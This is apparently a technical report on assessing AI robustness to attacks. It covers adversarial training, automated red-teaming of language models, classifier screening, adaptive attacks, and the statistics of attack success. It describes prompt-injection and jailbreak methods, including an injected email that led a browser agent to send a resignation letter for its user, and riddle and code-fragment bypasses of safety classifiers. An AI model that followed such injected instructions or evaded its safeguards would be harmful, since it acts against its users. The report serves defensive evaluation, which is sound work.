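Language models have no equivalent of the pixel limit. An attacker can write anything in an email that the model will read, and no program can search every possible email. Developers therefore collect attacks that have worked, or use other models to write new ones, and train the model to respond properly to each.

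Shi and colleagues first generated a wide variety of conversations in which Gemini uses tools such as email and calendars and has access to private information. Four automated attackers then wrote the injected instructions. In the first, one model proposes an instruction and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini would comply. The second adds random fragments of text to an instruction and keeps those that raise this probability. The third uses only Gemini's answers, and favours instructions that bring the answer closer to the desired function call. The fourth uses a model to write thousands of variations on instructions that have already worked.

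Shi and colleagues also needed a good response to each successful attack for Gemini to learn from. They ran the attack again with a warning in the prompt not to reveal private information, and kept the responses in which the attack failed. A classifier then removed any response that still tried to follow the injected instruction. They fine-tuned Gemini on the remaining pairs of attacks and responses, so that it learnt, for example, to summarise an email without forwarding anyone's passport number. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses and so doesn't need an example response for every attack.

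This resembles the min-max loop, since the automated attackers search for the worst input and fine-tuning lowers the loss on it. But the attackers search only the instructions they happen to generate, so even perfect results on those would not provide the guarantee that the min-max formula provides for a fixed set of changes.

To measure the gain from adversarial training, Shi and colleagues used 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools that were not in the training data, so the model could not succeed by memorising what to do with each tool. The attacks worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, the version with adversarial training. Training may not account for the whole drop, because the two models differ in other ways and an attack tuned to one model can be less effective on another. Shi and colleagues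 warn that the 18% figure overstates Gemini 2.5's robustness, because attacks designed against it succeeded considerably more often.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a similar loop that OpenAI runs continuously for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. This attacker can try an injection in a simulator, read how the agent reasoned and acted, and revise the injection several times before finalizing it. One of its attacks was an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on such attacks, giving priority to those that currently work. It published no attack success rates from before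 and after this training, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped.

Anthropic places prompt injections in simulated web pages during reinforcement learning and rewards its Claude models for recognising and refusing them. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes July results from an injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5, and 16.5% against the best model from another company. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it covered. None of these figures isolates the effect of training on injections, because successive models differ in many ways.

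### Training separate classifiers to screen inputs and outputs

A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and train separate models, called classifiers, to screen its inputs and outputs. Anthropic does this to keep Claude from helping people make weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a written list of forbidden topics, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry. A language model without the usual safety training then wrote requests and answers on both kinds of topic. The permitted examples were included to keep the classifiers from blocking harmless questions.

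Next, Sharma and colleagues disguised the examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it write new attacks. They used all these examples to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier scores an answer while the main model is still writing it, so it can stop the answer before it is finished.

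In automated tests on chemical weapons, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks held out from training from 86% to under 5%. Classifiers trained on more kinds of disguise generally did better, which is a good reason to include varied attacks in an attack set rather than many examples of the same technique.

Later testing revealed two ways around these classifiers. In one, the attacker scattered pieces of a forbidden question through computer code and told the model to put them together. In the other, the attacker had the model answer in riddles or replace chemical names with harmless words. The output classifier received only the answer, so it could miss what the riddle was about. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question. The existing kind of input classifier worked once it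 received both, so they didn't need a new training method.

Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. At the older system's rate, they would have found about 4 in 226,000 queries, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In a later version, which used its more compute-intensive classifier only on suspicious conversations, testers found 5 in 569,000 queries, compared with about 11 at the older rate. That test used different questions, but together the two results make a real improvement more likely.

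Screening works well against prompt injection too. In tests of Anthropic's browser extension, the company's attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones, including better classifiers. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 3.7% without two layers of protection and zero with them, across 129 scenarios. The headline slightly overstates the result, because even if the scenarios are typical of real use, zero successes in 129 is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

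It isn't obvious how to grade a system that protects its main model with classifiers. Breier and colleagues ask whether the firm trained its models against attacks, and the main model may have had no such training. If users can reach the model only through the classifiers, it seems fair to treat the whole system as one model and give credit for training the classifiers. If the firm publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run it without the classifiers, so the classifiers shouldn't count.

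### Writing the attack set down

A set of attacks is "pre-defined" only if the firm chose it before the training, and an assessor can't check that without a dated document. Here is what the document might contain for two hypothetical models:

| Entry | Road-sign classifier | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Pixel changes found by projected gradient descent | Instructions hidden in emails, written by two named attack programs |
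| Strength | Each pixel value moves by at most 8 out of 255; 20 steps | Up to 500 words; up to 2,000 trial queries to develop each attack |
| Attempts | 5 random starts per photograph | 15 emails per scenario |
| Attacker's knowledge | Everything, including the parameters | The model's answers, but not the private information |
| Success | The model names the wrong sign in at least one attempt | The assistant sends private information to the attacker in at least one attempt |
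| Version and date | Attack set 3, 1 October 2026 | Attack set 7, 1 October 2026 |

The measured success rate of an attack depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The rate for a hundred attempts can't be calculated from the rate for one. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. The real figure is lower, presumably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The firm therefore has to test with the number of attempts it expects from a real attacker.

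Anyone reporting an attack success rate also has to state what it counts. Anthropic's browser test, which produced the 1.4% figure, also used Opus 4.5 and gave the attacker a hundred attempts in each environment. But the 1.4% is the share of individual attacks that worked, while the 63% is the chance that at least one attempt in a hundred works. The attacks differed too, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

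An attack's strength depends on how hard the attacker searches as well as how much the attacker may change. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 50.0% accurate under a 7-step attack and 45.8% accurate under a 20-step attack with the same limit on changes to each pixel. A description of an attack on a language model should also include the setting. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

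Even a standard test can give different scores depending on the version used. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used AutoAttack without one of its four methods and on only a quarter of the test images, and its accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than those on RobustBench. That small difference could change the ranking of two models with close scores. A firm that keeps adding attacks, as OpenAI does, should save a copy of the set with each version of the model. Otherwise it can't tell later whether a better score came from a better model or an easier test.

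The document should also list which examples the firm used for training and which it kept for testing. Shi and colleagues trained Gemini on attacks through the email function but kept attacks through the calendar function for testing. A firm with only one tool can still hold back some conversations and some of the injected instructions.

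## Testing against attacks the training left out

By holding back some examples of a listed attack, a firm can check whether its model has only memorised the rest. It learns nothing that way about attacks that were never on the list. An attacker can get past a predefined set in four ways, shown here for a road-sign classifier trained against pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255:

| What the attacker does | Example |
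|---|---|
| Uses a stronger version of a listed attack | Changes each pixel value by up to 16 |
| Uses a different kind of attack | Tilts the sign or puts a sticker on it |
| Adapts an attack to the defence | Finds out how the firm trained the model and looks for what the training missed |
| Attacks another part of the system | Replaces the model file on the firm's server |

### A stronger version of a listed attack

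The linear classifier from the previous section, with weights (1, −2, 0.5), classified a stop sign correctly with a margin of 0.5 when the attacker could change each feature by at most 0.1. If the attacker can change each feature by 0.2, the largest possible drop in the score doubles to 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7. The stop sign's score can then fall to −0.2, and the classifier gets it wrong. The adversarial training in that example doesn't prevent this error, because the updated weights give the stop sign a margin of 0.582 and the attacker can lower the score by 0.712.

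Neural networks have the same problem, as the results at different pixel limits in the previous section showed. Testers can check for it by raising just one setting, the pixel limit, so a firm has little excuse for reporting results at only one limit.

### A different kind of attack

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs to resist small changes to every pixel. It classified 71.0% of them correctly under that attack. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each photograph, between that attack and one that limits only the total change, and so can alter a few pixels a lot. It fell to 8.7% when the alternative was to rotate the photograph by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels.

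Adding the missing attack to the training helped. Tramèr and Boneh trained a new network on whichever altered version of each photograph raised the loss most. It scored 61.1% against the attacker who could choose between the two kinds of pixel change. If the two defences had not conflicted, it could have reached about 66%, the accuracy of a network trained and tested on only the harder attack.

Training a network against both pixel changes and rotations still left out combinations of the two. The network was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to pick one of them for each photograph, but only 56.0% accurate when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes.

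Firms that test against several attacks often report the average, which can overstate robustness. The network that scored 16.4% against an attacker who could choose between two attacks averaged 44.9% across them. A real attacker will use whichever attack works, so the figure to ask for is the share of inputs the model gets right under every attack tried.

In these experiments, the researchers knew both attacks in advance. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test from eight attacks that developers are not allowed to train on. The attacks overlay a photograph with wood grain, snowflakes or coloured polygons, for example, or warp it, and a program searches for the version that does the most damage. The table shows how often four networks still recognised what was in the photograph:

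| Network | Small pixel changes | Eight unforeseen attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no adversarial training | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained against small changes to every pixel | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against changes limited in overall size | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 0.0% | 19.2% |

Adversarial training helped only a little against the unforeseen attacks. The network that scored 38.9% on the attack it was trained on scored 23.9% under the wood-grain attack and 0.7% under the polygons. The last network in the table, which is newer and larger, scored higher on unforeseen attacks than both adversarially trained networks, even though it got every image wrong under small pixel changes. Ranking the four networks by their training records would therefore have placed it too low.

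Lengthening the list of attacks used in training seems to protect a model mainly against the listed attacks, and training harder can weaken it against others. In an earlier version of the paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks and scored each so that 100 roughly means "as good as a network trained against this very attack". As they raised the limit on pixel changes during training from 4 to 32, the score against pixel changes rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score against six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Training against two kinds of pixel change instead of one took twice the computing power and raised the best unforeseen score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

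### An attack adapted to the defence

Defensive distillation is an early example of a defence defeated by an adaptive attack. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a network on the probabilities another network output (such as 90% a "4" and 10% a "9") instead of on plain answers. On one network, this cut the attack success rate from 95% to under 0.5%.

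Eight months later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, trained such a network to read handwritten digits. An existing attack succeeded 0.45% of the time, but a version they adapted to the defence succeeded 96.4% of the time, compared with 86% against an ordinary network. Distillation clearly wasn't protecting this network, though the comparison doesn't show that it makes networks weaker, because they had tuned the attack for distilled ones. Distillation had shrunk the gradients that the older attack followed, so that attack could no longer find the inputs that still fooled the network. A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by the same two researchers, presented three attacks that succeeded 100% of the time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

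Seven years after that, Jedrzejewski and colleagues still listed network distillation, the general technique behind this defence, as a level 1 activity for model hardening in MLSMM. The wording probably came from MITRE ATLAS. The model hardening entry in CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Course of Action*, a Luxembourg security centre's copy of the ATLAS countermeasures, gives the same two examples, adversarial training and network distillation. A firm could therefore reach level 1 with a defence that researchers had defeated in 2016, and level 2 if it distilled every model as standard. An assessor should ask which hardening methods a firm uses and find out whether anyone has broken them.

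Researchers responded to such failures by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether those tests were good enough. They chose 13 defences that leading conferences had accepted, each based on a different idea, and studied the paper and code for each before designing an attack. All 13 failed, and most added no robustness. The designers of 12 defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

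The designers had often tested their defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting it. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have beaten all 13 defences. They also found that several defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. So when a firm states that it ran an adaptive attack, the assessor also needs to know who designed the attack, how long they worked on it and what else they tried.

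Five years later, the same thing happened with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it used automated attackers that improve with feedback as well as a competition with more than 500 human participants. These are some of the results for the automated attackers:

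| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text in the prompt | Over 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injections | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens inputs with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

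Spotlighting had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of fixed attacks, and Meta SecAlign 2%. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the defences because they tested them on different tasks. They also gave their attackers a great deal of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. Their results therefore don't show how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, and the team still considers detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

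Circuit Breakers and Meta SecAlign matter most for a robustness grade, because a firm that used either on its critical models would probably qualify for "partially implemented". Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of both defenses to training on attacks prepared in advance. They think adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only when a program searches for new attacks on the model during training, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for. A predefined set should therefore consist of attack programs, like the automated attackers that Google DeepMind ran against Gemini, rather than a file of old prompts.

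Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That now looks too strong, given how well the automated attackers did in 2025, but people are still better. On a selection of scenarios that both tried, one automated attacker succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

### An attack on another part of the system

An attacker may not need to fool a model if they can replace it, and MITRE ATLAS includes case studies where this was possible. In 2023, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 private stores of packaged software that firms had left open to the internet by mistake. The stores held more than 1,000 AI models, and about 70% of the stores let outsiders change their contents, so an attacker could have swapped a hardened model for a sabotaged one. In another case that year, a researcher opened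 accounts in the names of real organisations on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Employees took the accounts for official ones and asked to join, which meant the researcher could replace any model they uploaded.

Adversarial training does not help in either case. The remedies are access controls and checks that nobody has altered the model file, which an assessor should grade as ordinary security controls. But someone who reads only the robustness grade may not realise that it excludes these attacks, so the assessor should say so next to the grade.

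Other parts of a system can also make up for a weak model. The phishing pages with altered logos, described at the start of the report, got past the model that compares logos, but other components of the same detector caught them. A firm that sees only the results for the whole system may not notice that its model has failed until someone changes the other components, so it is worth attacking the model on its own as well and reporting the two results separately.

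### How to run the test

The firm should first sort its attacks into families, which are groups of attacks that alter the input in the same way, such as all small pixel changes or all rotations. Before training starts, it should set aside at least one whole family and keep it from everyone who trains or tunes the model. Kaufmann and colleagues published 19 attacks that suit this purpose. They use 8 for the test and leave the other 11 for tuning defences and for fuller evaluations. If the held-out family breaks the model, the firm should train against that family and hold out a new one for the next test.

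Testers should try each family of attacks at several strengths. One network that Kang and colleagues examined seemed to resist slightly warped photographs but failed when the warping was stronger. They recommend testing each attack at six strengths.

Next, the firm commissions adaptive testing from people who did not build the defence. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence in the system. Testers who have to work out what the defences are have less time to attack them, though some firms will hesitate to share the details. People and programs find different weaknesses, so a firm that can afford both should use both.

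The firm and the testers should agree on the attacker's budget before they see any results, so that the firm can't end the test while the results still look good. The budget should cover the number of attempts, computing time, hours of expert work and knowledge of the model. For the email assistant in the previous section, it might be 20,000 queries and ten days' work by two specialists with full documentation. The budget also has to be realistic. Nasr and colleagues would not regard a defence as truly secure if an attacker could overcome it by running a cluster of ordinary graphics processors for 24 hours.

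Good results can also mean that the attack was faulty. These are some signs of false robustness:

- **The model resists attacks that use gradients but not attacks that don't.** Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on handwritten digits against three kinds of pixel change. It appeared to resist all three, but its accuracy fell to about 50% once they added attacks that work without gradients. The training had hidden the gradients without removing the weakness, as distillation does.
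- **Accuracy stays high however much the attacker may change.** If attackers can replace the whole photograph, no model should do better than guessing. When one does, the attack software probably has a bug.
- **The attack success rate is near zero on a public benchmark, and there is no other evidence.** Nasr and colleagues found that defences with such results were often among the easiest to break.
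- **Only another model has judged which attacks succeeded.** Attackers can fool these automated judges too, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

Carlini and Wagner also raise a question that an assessor can ask without running any tests: why did the attack fail? A firm that can explain the failure has better evidence than one that can only report a low attack success rate, because the explanation may show whether a small change to the attack would make it work.

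### What a test without a single success proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of succeeding, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{300}$. For $p = 1\%$, that is $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$, or about 5%. A higher success rate would make 300 failures even less likely, so the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately this upper limit.

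Attackers can repeat an attack that succeeds only 1% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 of them all fail is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Even after a test with no successes, the firm can't rule out a success rate high enough for a persistent attacker to usually succeed.

The same arithmetic shows how large a test a firm needs. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds no more than 5% of the time, the firm has to show that the success rate per attempt is at most about 0.05%. That takes roughly 5,840 attempts without a success. An automated attacker can make that many in a reasonable time, but human testers would struggle to.

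Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and that the real attacker's attempts resemble the testers', and neither assumption is quite true. Repeated attempts may help an attacker less than the formula predicts, as they did in the benchmark of Claude Opus 4.5, or more if the attacker learns from each failure. And 5,840 failed attempts from one family of attacks provide no bound for another family.

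### Where language models stand

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs specialists who look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, they found one in every system they tested. This 100% success rate obscures a large improvement between some models. An expert needed 40 times longer to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model than in another released six months earlier.

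In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Protection also varied by subject, from about 5 hours for biological misuse to 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with public parameters were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so a buyer cannot assume that the most capable model is the hardest to attack. Davies credits the gains in resistance to engineering work on safeguards.

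In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It could make the figures in hours out of date, because an attacker with such a program would no longer need an expert for every new model.

The 2.0% success rate for prompt injection against Claude Opus 5 in the previous section is far lower than the rates Nasr and colleagues achieved, but the attackers, tasks and budgets were different. It seems safest to treat 2.0% as the minimum a determined attacker could achieve, since more attempts can only raise the rate.

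When every system eventually fails, the effort needed to break one is more informative than whether it broke. A firm could use AISI's approach and report that two specialists with full knowledge of the defences found no universal jailbreak in 40 hours, or that they found one after six hours.

### Whether a firm can show robustness against "potential attacks"

If the "potential attacks" in Breier and colleagues' top grade mean every attack anyone might devise, no test can show that a model resists them. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Carlini and Wagner agree that nobody can test against all future attacks.

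It may not be possible for a model to resist several types of attack at once. Tramèr and Boneh prove that it isn't for a simple artificial task with two categories. Each input has one strong feature, which usually points to the right category, and many weak ones, which are informative only when added together. An attacker who changes every feature slightly can cancel out the weak ones, and an attacker who makes one large change can reverse the strong one. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists only the first attacker, and one that relies on the weak features resists only the second. No classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Real data is more complicated, and they don't claim that the conflict is always so severe. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy under attack by about 5 percentage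 points.

The best reply to these doubts is certified robustness, a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. For the linear classifier, the proof takes one line. The stop sign with a margin of 0.5 is safe as long as the attacker changes each feature by less than 0.5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 0.143, because a smaller change can't bring the score down to zero. The guarantee covers every attack within the limit, including those nobody has thought of yet, so an adaptive attacker gains nothing by studying the defence. The other stop sign, with a margin of 0.3, has a limit of 0.086. If these two signs were the whole test set, the classifier's certified accuracy at a limit of 0.1 would be 50%.

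The worst case is usually too hard to calculate exactly for a large neural network. Certification methods instead calculate a value that the worst case cannot exceed, but this value is often so pessimistic that safe inputs don't get a certificate. Tramèr and Boneh describe the resulting guarantees as much weaker than the robustness that adversarial training achieves in tests, and expect the gap to widen when a certificate has to cover several kinds of change. A firm may therefore have to choose between a modest figure that it can prove and a higher one that the next attack may show to be wrong.

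A certificate also covers only the changes it specifies. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues that altered an image beyond the certified limit without the change being visible to people. The defence gave the wrong answer for the altered image but still issued a certificate. That certificate guaranteed only that small further changes would not alter the answer, not that the answer was right.

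A certificate needs an exact limit on what the attacker may change, and language models have no such limit. For these models, a company can get stronger guarantees by restricting the system around the model. MITRE ATLAS recommends limiting which tools an AI agent can use once it has read untrusted material, and always asking the user to confirm actions with serious consequences. If the email assistant can't send anything without the user's approval, a hidden instruction can't make it send a passport number on its own, however the instruction is worded, though the user might still approve the message by mistake.

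An assessor can therefore award the top grade only for the attacks in each model's threat model. The record should list which of these attacks the firm has ruled out by proof, which testers tried within an agreed budget, and which nobody has tested. A firm that can complete this record for every model has done more than most of the designers whose defences failed in these experiments.

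## Measuring what robustness costs in one model

Adversarial training takes extra computing time, usually lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and must be repeated as attacks improve. A protected language model may also refuse harmless requests and need more computation for each query. A developer can measure most of these drawbacks by building or running the same model with and without the defence.

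### Computing time in training

An ordinary training update takes one pass through the network, forwards to calculate the loss and then backwards to find how each parameter affects it. Each step of projected gradient descent, the attack that Mądry and colleagues train against, takes another full pass to find how each pixel affects the loss. An update that trains against a $k$-step attack therefore takes $k + 1$ passes. With 7 steps, each update takes 8 passes, or about 8 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

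Timings agree with this rule. In *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), each run through the CIFAR-10 training photographs took 104.9 seconds with a 7-step attack and 25.4 seconds with a single-step attack. The rule predicts a ratio of 8 to 2, or 4, and the measured ratio was 4.1.

Whole training runs can take slightly less time than the rule predicts. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for training with a 7-step attack, which is 6.9 times as long. The multiple grows with the number of attack steps. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, one team's training with a 10-step attack took 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. Another team's training with a 30-step attack took 31 times as much and occupied 128 graphics processors.

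### Cheaper training and how it fails

Shafahi and colleagues' "free" method uses each backward pass both to update the parameters and to strengthen the attack. Each pass moves the attack only one step, so the method trains on the same batch of photographs several times in a row and makes fewer runs through the data to compensate. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training. The network was 46.3% accurate under attack, compared with 45.5% for the network trained with the 7-step attack, but its clean accuracy was about one point lower.

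The tradeoff was worse on ImageNet. With pixel changes of up to 4/255, free training reached 31.8% robust accuracy, while training against a 2-step attack reached 36.3% but took 3.5 times as long.

Wong and colleagues' "fast" method generates each attack with a single large step from a random starting point, so each update takes two passes. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, while Mądry and colleagues' code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from techniques that speed up any training, such as lower-precision arithmetic. With the same techniques, 7-step training took 17.5 minutes, so the single-step attack made training only about 2.8 times faster.

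Single-step training can also collapse without warning, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports one such collapse around the 23rd pass through the data. Accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the single-step attack used in training rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested only with the training attack would have mistaken the collapse for the best result so far.

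The random start helps only when the attack is small. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, it worked for pixel changes of up to 9/255 but left 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. Their GradAlign method penalises the network when its gradients differ between neighbouring points, so that a single step stays a good guide to the worst change. It works up to 16/255, but *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that it makes training take 3 to 4 times as long, which cancels most or all of the time saved by using a single step.

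Later methods are better, but their results don't always carry over to new data. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on a subset of ImageNet, where the methods reached robust accuracies of 15.5% and 17.2%. On a set of medical images, both scored 1.9%, while the paper's own method scored 35.5%. Adjusting the settings of older methods didn't solve the problem. Either no setting worked on the medical images, or the one that did was much worse on other data. A firm with one dataset can accept the second outcome, but it still has to pay to find the setting that works.

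Two checks can catch a collapse with little extra compute. Wong and colleagues measure accuracy under a multi-step attack on a small batch during training, and stop training when it drops. Teymourian and colleagues compare two gradients that training already calculates. In one run, the gradients' similarity began to fall about 50 updates before the collapse showed up in the accuracies.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared over twenty methods with the same network, data and training schedule, and ran each method three times. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results:

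| Method | Training time (seconds) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step, with averaged parameters | 7,027 | 82.4% | 50.5% | 0.2 |
| LIET | 2,605 | 80.7% | 50.0% | 0.2 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 1,824 | 80.5% | 48.6% | 0.4 |
| FGSM-RS (Wong and colleagues' method) | 1,902 | 77.7% | 43.1% | 5.3 |
| ELLE | 2,943 | 77.8% | 32.5% | 25.3 |

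LIET nearly matched multi-step training and took 37% as long. ELLE's figures are consistent with two runs reaching about 47% and a third collapsing to about 3%. A firm that trained only once might have seen just the good result, so the budget for a fast method should cover at least three runs.

The budget may also need to cover a graphics processor with more memory. On a harder dataset, a method called FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 gigabytes, compared with 4.6 for multi-step training.

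### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

To measure lost accuracy, a developer trains the same network on the same data with and without attacks, then compares the two versions' accuracy on unaltered images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) gives a typical early result for CIFAR-10, where adversarial training lowered this accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, raising errors from 48 to 127 per 1,000 images.

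The measured loss of accuracy depends on which networks are compared. *VanillaBench* compares robust ImageNet networks, whose clean accuracies range from 50% to 84%, with an ordinary network that scores 93.58%. The gap is about 10 to 44 points, but some of it is due to the ordinary network's better design. Comparisons between networks of the same design still show a substantial loss.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. The paper proves that it is unavoidable in an artificial task like Tramèr and Boneh's, with many weak features and one strong one. In this version of the task, the strong feature points to the right category 95% of the time.

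Suppose there are 10,000 weak features. Each has an average value of 0.03 in the direction of the right category, with random noise of standard deviation 1. One weak feature is almost useless, but the noise in the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The average is three standard deviations on the right side of zero, so a classifier that uses it is over 99% accurate. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 moves the average to −0.03, and the same classifier is wrong over 99% of the time. A shift of that size hardly changes the strong feature, whose value is 1 or −1.

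This conflict applies to every classifier. A classifier that is 99% accurate on 100 unaltered inputs makes only one error. The strong feature is wrong on 5 of those inputs, so the classifier must get at least 4 of the 5 right. To do that, it must follow the weak features at least 80% of the time when they disagree with the strong one. The attacker then reverses the weak features on the 95 inputs where the strong feature is right. The classifier still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, so it gets at most 19 of the 95 right. On the other 5 inputs, the attacker can make both kinds of feature wrong.

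If the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's clean error is at most $\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$. For $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both.

### Choosing a balance

If a model can't have the best of both, its developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, offer a method called TRADES, which has a setting for this. In the notation of the earlier training formula, with $f_\theta(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$, its aim is:

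$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\beta\,\max_{\delta_i\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. The second measures how far an attacker can move the model's output away from its output on the unaltered input, whether or not that output was right. The developer chooses $\beta$, and a larger value puts more weight on resisting attacks. Zhang and colleagues, who write it as $1/\lambda$, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 at several values:

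| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The gain in robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost shrinks steadily. Going from 0.1 to 0.4 adds 15 points of robust accuracy and loses 3.4 points of clean accuracy, while going from 3 to 5 adds 1 point and loses 2.1.

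Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on what share of inputs comes from attackers and how much harm successful attacks do. If all errors were equally harmful, the first change would be worthwhile only if attackers sent more than about 18% of inputs, and the second only if they sent more than 68%. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the thresholds fall to about 0.2% and 2%. A firm that has never estimated the attackers' share of inputs and the harm from successful attacks has no good basis for choosing $\beta$.

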